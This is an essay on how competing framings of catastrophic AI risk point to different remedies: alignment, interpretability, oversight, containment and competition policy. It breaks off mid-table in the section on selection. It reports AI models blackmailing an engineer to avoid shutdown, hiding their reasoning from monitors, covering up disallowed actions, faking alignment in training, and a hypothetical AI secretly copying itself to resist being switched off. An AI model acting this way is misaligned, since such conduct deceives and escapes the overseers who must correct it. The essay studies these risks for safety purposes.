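# How the choice of AI risk framing shapes which safety interventions look valuable

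## What a risk framing is and how it points to a remedy

A risk framing is a way of describing a danger that emphasizes some causes and so suggests some remedies over others. The idea matters in the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because people who agree that the danger is grave often disagree about what it consists of. Some researchers think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Two of them may assign the same probability to this outcome and still propose different remedies. One may blame the goals that an AI system picks up in training and ask for money for laboratory research, while the other may blame the race between AI companies and ask for new laws.

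### Entman's four functions

Much academic work on framing starts from *Framing* (1993), an article by the political communication scholar Robert Entman. He argued that framing consists of selection and salience, meaning that a communicator picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A frame can do up to four things: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement on whoever is responsible, and recommend a treatment.

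His example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Journalists using it treated a civil war abroad as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side. A reader who accepted the diagnosis and the judgement needed little further argument to accept the treatment.

Entman added that a text need not include all four functions, and many warnings about AI don't. Someone who says only that AI companies are racing each other has named a cause but left the audience to work out the remedy. One listener will think of a treaty, another of a merger, and a third may conclude that their own country should race harder.

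What a communicator omits matters as much as what they include. Entman noted that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news coverage presented two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Politicians argued hard over these two options, while negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait hardly came up. People can therefore disagree strongly while sharing the same framing. Researchers could argue for years over which method of training AI systems deserves a grant without anyone asking whether companies should train such systems at all.

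Scholars now apply Entman's scheme to AI. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) sorted writing about generative AI by his functions and found five recurring treatments in media discourse: expand access to the technology, resist it, regulate it, mitigate its harms, or reform it. Expanding access and resisting are nearly opposites, so writing on the same subject can recommend very different remedies. Entman also warned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it affects readers, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

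### Threat models, labels and value judgements

People often use "framing" loosely for three other things.

A threat model is a set of true or false claims about how a harm would come about. Alignment Forum's *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference page on a site for AI safety researchers, describes a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. For example, one might claim that an AI system that learned from human ratings will deceive its raters once it can do so undetected. Researchers can look for evidence for or against this claim. Two people who both believe it might still frame the danger differently, one focusing on the system's goals and the other on the company that released the system before anyone had checked it.

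A label can name a subject without identifying a cause of harm or recommending a treatment. One example is "super intelligence", the term President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) pointed out that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using the old term in December, and that AI developers typically keep the word "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. But Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a frame can become encoded in a term such as "affirmative action", after which a speaker who picks a different word risks losing credibility.

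A value judgement concerns what is good or bad, or how much danger is acceptable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define risk tolerance as the level of risk that a person or organisation is willing to take on. Suppose two officials both think that releasing a new model carries a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. One would release it because it could speed up medical research, and the other would not. They agree about how AI works, and no discovery about AI would resolve their dispute. In ordinary speech, value judgements are harder to separate from framings, since moral judgement is one of Entman's four functions of framing and most framings include some.

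### Three framings and five kinds of intervention

Three framings of catastrophic AI risk recur in the literature:

- On the goal-and-power framing, the risk is AI systems with unintended goals that gain power in order to pursue them.
- On the selection framing, the risk is competition that spreads whichever AI systems and practices win, at the expense of human influence.
- On the loss-of-control framing, the risk is that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, whatever the cause.

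A single event could fit all of these descriptions. Suppose a company under commercial pressure releases a system with a goal that nobody intended, the system acquires money and computing power, and the company's staff then find they cannot shut it down. People who use different descriptions would pick out different parts of this story as the thing to fix.

An intervention is any research, rule, practice or institution meant to lower the risk. Five kinds come up again and again.

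Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Developers pursue it largely through training, for instance by rewarding outputs that human raters approve of. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include matching the intentions, values or norms of communities and of society as a whole. A system that does what a reckless company intends is aligned in the narrow sense but may be badly misaligned in the broad one.

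Interpretability is research that explains an AI system's behaviour from its internal workings. It is needed because modern AI systems are neural networks, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Developers can see every number inside a network and still not know why it produced a given answer.

Oversight is human or automated checking of what AI systems do, with the power to correct them. In the simplest version, a person approves each action before the system carries it out. This gets harder as the system becomes more capable than the person. Google DeepMind's safety strategy, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), therefore includes using AI to help supervise AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work.) Leading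 developers already use AI to oversee AI internally, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself.

Containment limits what an AI system can reach or change, whatever its aims. Engineers might cut off its internet access or restrict which files it can alter, a practice known as sandboxing. Shah and colleagues treat the system as an untrusted insider, much as a bank's security staff plan for a dishonest employee. Containment is a second line of defence in case alignment fails.

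Competition policy, meaning rules that change how firms or states compete, can be used to reduce rivalry or to preserve it. Hua and Belfield (2021) observed in *AI & Antitrust* that competition law exists to protect rivalry between companies, which puts it in tension with cooperation on safe AI. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that commercial pressure raises the risk of a race to the bottom on safety, while fear of antitrust action may deter companies from testing each other's systems or sharing what they learn. The AI company Anthropic has since gone further than joint testing, saying in a passage quoted by the legal publication Lawfare that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Someone who blames the race will want the law to let companies agree to this, while someone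 who fears that one company will end up with all the power may want regulators to keep the rivalry going.

These tools come from different professions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces alignment, interpretability and the control of AI systems to a technical agenda that grew out of philosophers' worries about existential risk, especially those of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Competition policy is the work of lawyers and economists, so choosing between framings can look much like choosing whom to hire.

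### Dafoe's case for a broad portfolio

The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote in *AI Governance* (2020) that the best allocation of investment depends on "our beliefs about the nature of the problem". He distinguished three perspectives, which cut across the framings above.

From the superintelligence perspective, the central challenge is an AI agent with mental abilities far beyond those of humans. This perspective fits best with scenarios in which AI improves very fast, perhaps by improving itself. On this view, the priority is to help the groups most likely to build such an agent to have the best safety expertise, culture, organisation and infrastructure. Dafoe also linked the perspective to two governance problems. One is restraining the race between developers, who have a reason to cut corners if they think the winner takes everything. The other is deciding who controls a superintelligence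 and who shares in its benefits.

In the ecology perspective, a diverse population of AI systems develops across the world, and no single machine dominates. Some systems are like agents, and others are more like services or corporations. Dafoe's examples include the economist Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, in which evolved machine agents displace biological humans from the economy without any one moment of takeover.

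The general-purpose-technology perspective treats AI as something like steam power, electricity or computers. On this view, even mundane AI could shift military power, make surveillance cheaper, reduce labour's share of income, or unsettle nuclear deterrence by making hidden weapons easier to find.

Dafoe mostly treated the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives together when he described what they would fund. On these views, the overall risk may be just as high, but it is spread over many more scenarios, and so are the chances to reduce it. Existing institutions matter more, and the work calls for social scientists and policymakers alongside computer scientists. In his examples, judging whether AI raises the risk of nuclear war requires understanding nuclear command and control, and judging what he called value erosion requires understanding markets. Where competition is intense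 and a value such as safety, privacy or relative equality gets in the way of performance, decision-makers have an incentive to sacrifice it, which is the basic idea of the selection framing.

Dafoe favoured a broad and diverse portfolio. He saw merit in all of the perspectives, was very unsure which dynamics would prove critical, and did not think anyone had to pick just one. A person worried mainly about superintelligence still needs to know what sort of economy and international politics it would arrive in. Dafoe also argued that an indirect cause can deserve as much attention as a direct one. For example, policies to reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy. He admitted that breadth makes it harder to set priorities, because a funder who gives some weight to nearly every area has many more comparisons to make.

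Uncertainty alone does not justify Dafoe's conclusion that money should be spread across areas. If a given sum did ten times as much good in one area as in another, a funder who thought both dangers equally likely and equally bad should put everything into the better area until the returns there fell. The case for spreading the money depends on the returns in each area and on how the kinds of work interact. Dafoe described some of these interactions. Progress in managing competition can lower the burden on safety research, which makes the two partial substitutes, while in other cases each makes the other more useful. He also guessed that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lies in things other than its written answers, such as trained people, credibility and connections. If he is right, a wide pool of experts is worth more. But his guess is about how research influences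 decisions, and somebody could hold any of the three perspectives and reject it.

### Development models and risk models

*The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, by DeepMind safety researcher Rohin Shah, offers a way to find the gaps in such arguments. It divides a full threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to existential catastrophe. Researchers need the risk model to find solutions and the development model to make sure that those solutions apply to real systems.

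Shah's example was the utility maximiser, a hypothetical AI that scores every outcome and picks the action it expects to score highest. The risk model is that, for almost any way of scoring outcomes, plans that secure power, survival and resources will help the AI score higher. This readily suggests remedies. Designers could make the system pursue its goal less relentlessly, penalise it for large effects on the world, or have it learn the goal from human behaviour. But Shah put two question marks in the box for how anyone would build such a machine.

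He found the opposite gap with language models, which learn by predicting missing words. He thought it plausible that powerful AI would come from them, but he had no risk model for them and no answer to which solutions would help.

Shah's own proposal tried to supply both halves. In it, developers train neural networks on diverse tasks until the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for example because of a pandemic, and a system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. This story points to four specific interventions: training on the right objective, using interpretability to check that the network learned the right concept, searching for cases where it goes wrong, and having it fall back on a safe default in unfamiliar conditions.

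Framings can have the same gaps. "AI will seek power" is half of a threat model because it leaves out how people build the AI. Dafoe reported that critics of the superintelligence perspective make this objection, saying that it relies on strong assumptions about what advanced AI will be like. "AI will spread through the economy as electricity did" has the opposite gap, because it leaves out the steps that would lead to catastrophe.

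Assumptions about how AI will develop can change the remedy even when people agree on the danger. Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that fit present training methods over approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees that may not be ready in time. They also assume that AI's abilities will not jump suddenly relative to increases in computing power and research effort, which lets them test their methods and correct them as they go. A reader who shares their fear of misaligned AI but rejects both assumptions could want a quite different programme of research.

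The strategy also depends on who is acting. It sets aside structural risks, which are harms that arise from incentives and circumstances with no single party clearly at fault. Shah and colleagues call these a much bigger category, but say they often need a tailored approach and are much harder for an AI developer to address. Dafoe is a co-author, and there is no inconsistency in that. A government reading the same list of dangers could reasonably start with structural risks.

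How people judge an account of a danger also depends on why they are studying it. *Threat Model Literature Review*, by members of DeepMind's safety team, compares published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. It judges their strengths and weaknesses by how well each account helps to generate and rank alignment projects. An account that led mainly to antitrust reform could score poorly on that test even if it were correct.

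This leaves open whether accepting a framing is enough to commit a person to a priority, or whether the priority depends on further premises about what people can change, how soon, and what they would have to give up.

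## Framing the risk as AI systems that seek power for their own goals

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the fullest argument for framing the risk as AI systems that seek power for their own goals. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each. Readers who accept the argument tend to favour alignment and interpretability research, but Carlsmith wrote that he was not addressing which interventions were available or how they compared with work on other problems.

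### Six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they understand reasonably well what would follow from gaining power over people.

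He asked how likely it was that all six premises would come true by 2070. Each estimate in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column lists interventions that could make each premise less likely.

| Premise | Estimate in 2021 | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Limits on computing power or on large training runs |
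| Strong incentives exist to build and deploy them | 80% | Liability, taxes, specialised tools that do the same work |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Alignment research, interpretability, better testing before release |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Licensing, containment, monitoring, international agreements |
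| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Oversight, computer security, plans for shutting systems down |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Giving AI systems values that would leave a good future even if they took over |

The alignment premise is only partly technical, because it compares how hard it is to build a safe system with how tempting it is to deploy an unsafe one. Carlsmith gave it a probability of only 40 per cent, partly because training might remove many power-seeking tendencies fairly easily. He also expected regulation, liability and fear of a public backlash to make deploying a doubtful system less attractive. A strict liability law could therefore make the premise false without any technical progress.

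Multiplying the six estimates gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called the number unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also thought 5 per cent was a little low, since AI systems could take power in ways that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith published these numbers before the release of ChatGPT, and a reader in 2026 may regard the first two premises as close to settled. Setting both to 100 per cent and leaving the other four unchanged gives an overall probability of just under 10 per cent.

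### What the multiplication implies

The full calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

If alignment research halved the third factor, from 40 to 20 per cent, the total would fall from 5.1 to about 2.6 per cent. If new liability rules instead halved the second factor, from 80 to 40 per cent, the total would fall by the same amount. Halving any one factor halves the product, so the form of the argument gives no reason to prefer alignment research to weakening incentives for deployment.

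The comparison changes slightly if reductions are measured in percentage points. Lowering a 40 per cent factor by ten points cuts the total by a quarter, while lowering an 80 per cent factor by ten points cuts it by an eighth. This would favour work on alignment over work on weakening incentives if a ten-point reduction were equally hard to achieve for every factor, which nobody has shown. Even then, alignment would only tie with stopping the problem from growing after deployment, because that factor is also 40 per cent.

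The halving rule also assumes that the other factors stay the same, which they may not in practice. If researchers solved only the easier alignment problems, the remaining failures would be the harder ones, which might be more likely to grow into a catastrophe. A pause that delayed APS systems until after 2070 would lower Carlsmith's number, but it might only postpone the danger. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims tested.

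The case for putting alignment first therefore depends on three premises beyond Carlsmith's six: that more research would make alignment much easier, that other developers would adopt the results, and that holding back deployment is impractical.

### Whether more research would make alignment easier

The most direct evidence comes from attempts to fix known failures. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes did flagrantly harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models.

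The researchers first generated scenarios that resembled the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they used responses in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

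A quite different dataset did equally well with a small fraction of the text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model takes no actions and has nothing of its own at stake, yet the training carried over to tests in which it acts and has something at stake. This dataset also produced better results on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. In separate experiments, Anthropic trained a model on stories about AI systems behaving admirably and on documents about its constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

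Training on scenarios like the test generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

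Seven months later, Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions their developers had disallowed.

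The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods carry over to new situations much better than others, which is a reason to fund the search for good ones. Lindsey's account suggests that developers can't yet count on having found them. Neither account shows how the methods will work on much more capable systems. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and they call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. Their colleague Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), had written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

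AI may make some of this research much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search the literature, propose a training method and test it on one failure at a time, such as deception or flattery. Across ten failures, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had used to develop them.

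This makes alignment look more tractable, but it weakens the case for paying people to do this work. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure. They contrast these with problems where human judges can't reliably tell whether a fix has worked. The power-seeking framing is mostly about problems of the second kind.

### Why interpretability matters more when behaviour misleads

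A behavioural test can't distinguish a system that shares its developers' aims from one that behaves well to avoid being retrained or withdrawn. If both are certain to pass, a developer who initially thinks the two equally likely should still think so after any number of passes.

Suppose the developer also has an imperfect tool that examines the network's internal workings. It flags 80 per cent of deceptive systems and mistakenly flags 10 per cent of honest ones. If it doesn't flag the system, the probability that the system is deceptive falls from 50 to about 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why even a flawed interpretability tool can be more useful than another test of behaviour.

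The problem continues after release. Carlsmith pointed out that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk. In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he used the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could go rogue and succeed. Developers want to know how a system would behave in those situations, but they can't safely create them to find out.

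Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for a while reading it gave developers a partial substitute for inspecting the models' internal activity. Lindsey warned that this is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concluded that methods for inspecting internal activity directly have become more urgent.

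*Threat Model Literature Review*, the survey by DeepMind's safety team, summarises a warning from Hubinger about tools that detect deception in AI models. If developers penalised a model during training whenever the tools detected deception, training would favour models whose deception the tools miss. Hubinger suggested using the tools early in training instead, to learn what goal a model is forming before it becomes deceptive.

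"Interpretability" also covers projects with different aims. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and measures its progress on them. Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help within about 18 months. A funder who accepts the argument about hidden goals still has to decide which kind of interpretability research to support.

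The value of these interventions depends on how common deception turns out to be. Carlsmith was unsure, because a deceptive system must have sufficiently long-term goals, gain enough from deployment to make the pretence worthwhile, and escape detection by people who are looking for deception. He thought companies might also deploy dangerous systems without being deceived, because they overestimated their own control or because competitors were doing the same. Better interpretability would help an overconfident company, but it would do little to stop one that knew the danger and deployed anyway.

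### Whether others would adopt a solution

A method that makes AI systems safer but slower or more expensive carries what researchers call an alignment tax. Carlsmith argued that, without strong coordination, the tax would put careful developers at a disadvantage, along with anyone using well-aligned systems to defend against badly aligned ones. If the tax is high enough, many AI systems could go without a technical solution even though one exists.

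The 2026 results are mildly encouraging because the advice dataset was small. Kutasov and colleagues used about 3 million tokens (fragments of text), a tiny amount by the standards of modern training. They hope other companies can apply similar techniques. But they developed the methods with Anthropic's own training systems and constitution, and they caution that details they haven't documented may matter elsewhere.

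Even alignment methods that are easy to adopt don't help if a developer has no interest in using them. Carlsmith expected less responsible developers to start using APS systems despite the risk, and others to feel pressure to follow. If the main obstacle is developers' unwillingness to use these methods, more alignment research adds little by itself. A law requiring every developer to meet a safety standard would make that research more valuable, so someone who holds the goal-and-power framing could reasonably prioritize the law.

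Wide adoption would also leave some dangers in place. For example, people disagree about whether well-aligned systems would prevent gradual disempowerment, but that is a separate dispute that belongs to the selection framing.

### Whether anyone can hold back deployment

Carlsmith assumed that at least some people would "barrel ahead anyway". He was pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. If he is right, limits on deployment will fail to stop some systems, and alignment research has the advantage that it could make even those systems less dangerous.

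But Carlsmith gave reasons to doubt this pessimism. Accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. By 2021 fewer countries had nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. People have also largely refrained from cloning humans, which he attributed to ethical objections rather than technical obstacles. An alarming AI failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans on some systems. He warned that such corrections might come too late if AI improved very fast.

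*Threat Model Literature Review* lists the remedies that Carlsmith considered, all of which he thought hard. Developers could keep systems specialised, but general ones are more profitable. They could confine systems to familiar circumstances, but more capable systems have more options in any circumstance. They could demand strong evidence of safety before release, but commercial pressure favours speed. They could also give systems the right objectives, but according to the review nobody knows how. Anyone who rejects limits on deployment because they are difficult should judge alignment by the same standard.

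Delaying dangerous AI systems usually complements alignment research. If governments could delay the most dangerous systems by five years, alignment researchers would have five more years to work. Their research would be unnecessary only if a ban lasted indefinitely.

### Different mechanisms call for different alignment research

A funder who accepts all these premises and spends the whole budget on alignment still needs to know why systems would end up with bad goals. Carlsmith doesn't commit to one explanation. *Threat Model Literature Review* criticises his argument for leaving out how developers arrive at APS systems, which makes it hard to turn the argument into concrete research questions. Other accounts in the review are more specific, and they make different projects look valuable.

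Some researchers attribute the problem to the reward used in training. In specification gaming, a system does what its training rewarded instead of what its designers wanted. In one account in the review, an agent's reward depends on the temperature of a room, but the agent can observe the reward only through a thermometer. A sufficiently capable agent might learn to tamper with it. This suggests improving the feedback, for example by judging how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself. The account doesn't apply to supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, so developers might also avoid the problem by choosing a different training method.

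A better reward wouldn't fix goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with a correct reward learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, which required keys. The agent learned to value the keys too, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The AI researcher Nate Soares expects a similar failure on a vast scale, in which an AI system's abilities carry over to new domains but the training that shaped its aims does not. A funder who agrees with him should care most about whether an alignment method keeps working as systems become much more capable.

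Rohin Shah's contribution to the review suggests another line of work, which is to design goals that an AI system could fully satisfy with modest means. Such goals would remove much of the reason to take over, even if they were slightly wrong. Shah imagines a system that scores plans by how many paperclips they produce. Printing nonsense yields none, and ordering paperclips with money from the designer's bank account yields a million. The system could make an astronomical number if it first secretly copied itself to other data centres and made sure that nobody could switch it off. This last plan scores highest only because the score keeps rising with more resources.

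These differences affect how a funder should read the experiments on Claude. The review summarises researcher Ajeya Cotra's scenario in which a model understands how its developers train it and plays along. She doubted that better human feedback or more varied training would be enough to prevent this. Kutasov and colleagues found that better and more varied data helped a lot. That is strong evidence for anyone who blames gaps in training data, but much weaker evidence against Cotra's scenario, because better data could teach such a model to pass more tests without changing its goals.

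### An objection to the power-seeking premise

All of this assumes that AI systems with faulty goals would seek power. The usual reason for thinking so is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so that systems with very different goals would all pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argued that this runs together three claims:

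- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last and strongest claim. David Thorstad noted that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, a slightly misaligned system needn't be dangerous. One that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea wouldn't threaten anyone. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about not disempowering humanity, or care about something else so much that the other goal outweighed this concern.

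Thorstad doubted that training mistakes would produce anything so extreme. He pointed out that many of the standard examples come from very simple systems, like the agent that collected keys, while language models understand what people mean well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would consider giving every living human tumours in order to cure cancer quickly, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

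That exchange is weak evidence, because an AI system can identify an act as wrong and still do it. In one transcript published by Kutasov and colleagues, a model wrote that exploiting an engineer's affair could be considered blackmail, then reasoned that the stakes were high enough to do it. Still, blackmailing one engineer is much less extreme than disempowering humanity, and further training made such behaviour rare on the tests.

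Thorstad is more persuasive on the mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simplified model of decision-making, keeping options open tends to be the best policy for most ways of assigning rewards. They defined the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V*(*s*) is the total reward an agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts optimally, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have.

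Suppose a patient agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and settle in any one of three others. If each of the four states has a different reward, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the possible arrangements of those rewards, so staying on is best in the other three quarters.

Thorstad replied by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If there are nine of these and three ways of staying on, a harmless state ranks highest in three quarters of the arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose to count sheep. Either adding such states is an easy fix for developers, or a clever agent would treat the nine states much as it treated the single shutdown state, in which case counting states doesn't predict what an agent will do. Thorstad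 added that training doesn't assign goals by shuffling them at random. He imagined someone who could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If a decent person's values for these four outcomes were shuffled, most arrangements would rank a crime highest, but it doesn't follow that the person is decent only by luck.

The best reply is to concede that the theorem proves little and defend a weaker claim. Thorstad disputes a claim about a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, so it could be true even if most do not. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also offers the framing some support. He found at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thought it might predict little, because people can't always rank an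 agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He found the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

This reply leaves the risk possible but doesn't justify returning to any particular probability estimate. Thorstad argued that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, which is different from showing that it won't happen. Someone whose estimate of 65 per cent rested mainly on instrumental convergence should lower it, perhaps by a lot.

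### What should change if the objection succeeds

Suppose a funder cuts the estimate for harmful power-seeking after deployment from 65 to 13 per cent. Carlsmith's total risk estimate then falls from about 5 to about 1 per cent. Halving either the alignment factor or the incentive to deploy now removes about half a percentage point of risk, down from about 2.6. The objection is therefore a reason to move money away from this risk altogether, but within Carlsmith's argument it is no reason to move money from alignment to limits on deployment. Thorstad mentioned poverty, global health and climate change as causes that would become relatively more attractive.

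Interventions with other uses would lose less value. Companies will want to stop their models from blackmailing people whether or not any model could take over the world, and Lindsey's team uses interpretability to find out why real incidents happened. Containment also guards against accidents and human criminals. Research that is useful only against a system secretly planning to take over would lose the most value. The dangers described by the selection and loss-of-control framings would remain, because they don't depend on any AI system wanting power.

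Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easiest to predict in agents that could plausibly gain near-absolute power. If so, developers and governments could focus on keeping AI systems out of that position. They might limit a system's access to weapons, money and computing power, whatever its goals.

A funder could also pay for evidence about the disputed premise. Thorstad argued that claims about power-seeking need firmer assumptions about how an AI system learns and what environment it learns in, and Turner and colleagues' model leaves both out. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a way to measure which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its behaviour. Thorstad's objection would be much weaker if researchers found that ordinary commercial training steadily made power-seeking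 more common, while Carlsmith's estimate would be hard to defend if the trait faded as training became broader.

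## Framing the risk as competition that selects against human influence

Training is only one of the processes that determine which traits AI systems end up with. Companies copy the products that sell, customers drop the ones that disappoint, and armies buy the systems that win. Under the selection framing, the danger is that these choices together could leave humans with little influence even if most developers built well-behaved systems. Like Dafoe's ecology perspective, this framing directs attention to the rules under which firms and states compete.

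### Three conditions for selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave the framing a Darwinian form. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, started from three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin had set out. None of them mentions genes or living things:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
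- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks argued that AI meets all three conditions. There will be many different systems, because armies, companies and private users want different things. Developers reuse the designs and data that worked before, so even a model they train from scratch resembles its predecessors. Users adopt some systems widely and abandon others. He compared this to web browsers, which changed from simple page viewers into today's software as users switched to better ones and rivals copied the successful ones.

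The conditions are easy to meet, so they show that selection will happen but not which traits it will favour. To identify those traits, Hendrycks needed the further claim that "selfish" systems spread faster. He used "selfish" to mean only that a system's behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not the system has any intentions. A parasite that hijacks an ant's behaviour is selfish in this sense.

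He imagined companies giving their AI agents different limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it should do better over time. Companies that keep people checking every decision likewise fall behind those that stop checking after a year without errors. Systems that a business can't easily switch off are also more likely to survive.

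But extra options help only if using them is still profitable after fines and lost customers. In Hendrycks's browser example, Internet Explorer lost users partly because it was unstable and vulnerable to security threats. The market favoured the safer product because users could notice the difference. Selection is more worrying where buyers can't see the harm or it falls on somebody else, as with pollution.

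Hendrycks cited the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The later system AlphaZero taught itself chess and could also learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Developers accepted the loss of transparency because performance improved. This shows that developers will give up a safety property when it gets in the way, but it doesn't show that their systems become selfish.

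Hendrycks's remedies included better training objectives, checks inside the AI system that work like a conscience, and institutions that encourage cooperation. He expected each to have weaknesses, so he wanted to combine them. He also thought unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection. He saw a use for alignment research but doubted it would be enough, because developers who skip it could outgrow those who do it.

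### Starting share and growth advantage

Some invented numbers make that last claim easier to examine. Suppose that 1 per cent of AI systems put human interests second, and that this type grows 10 per cent faster than the rest in each round of copying and replacement. The ratio of selfish systems to others starts at 1 to 99 and is 1.1 times larger after each round:

Ratio after *n* rounds = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (1 + *s*)^*n*

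Here *p* is the starting share and *s* is the growth advantage. The selfish type makes up half of all systems when the ratio reaches 1, which happens after this many rounds:

*n* = ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / ln(1 + *s*)

| Case | Starting share | Growth advantage | Rounds until half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1% | 10% | 48 |
| Better alignment cuts the starting share | 0.1% | 10% | 72 |
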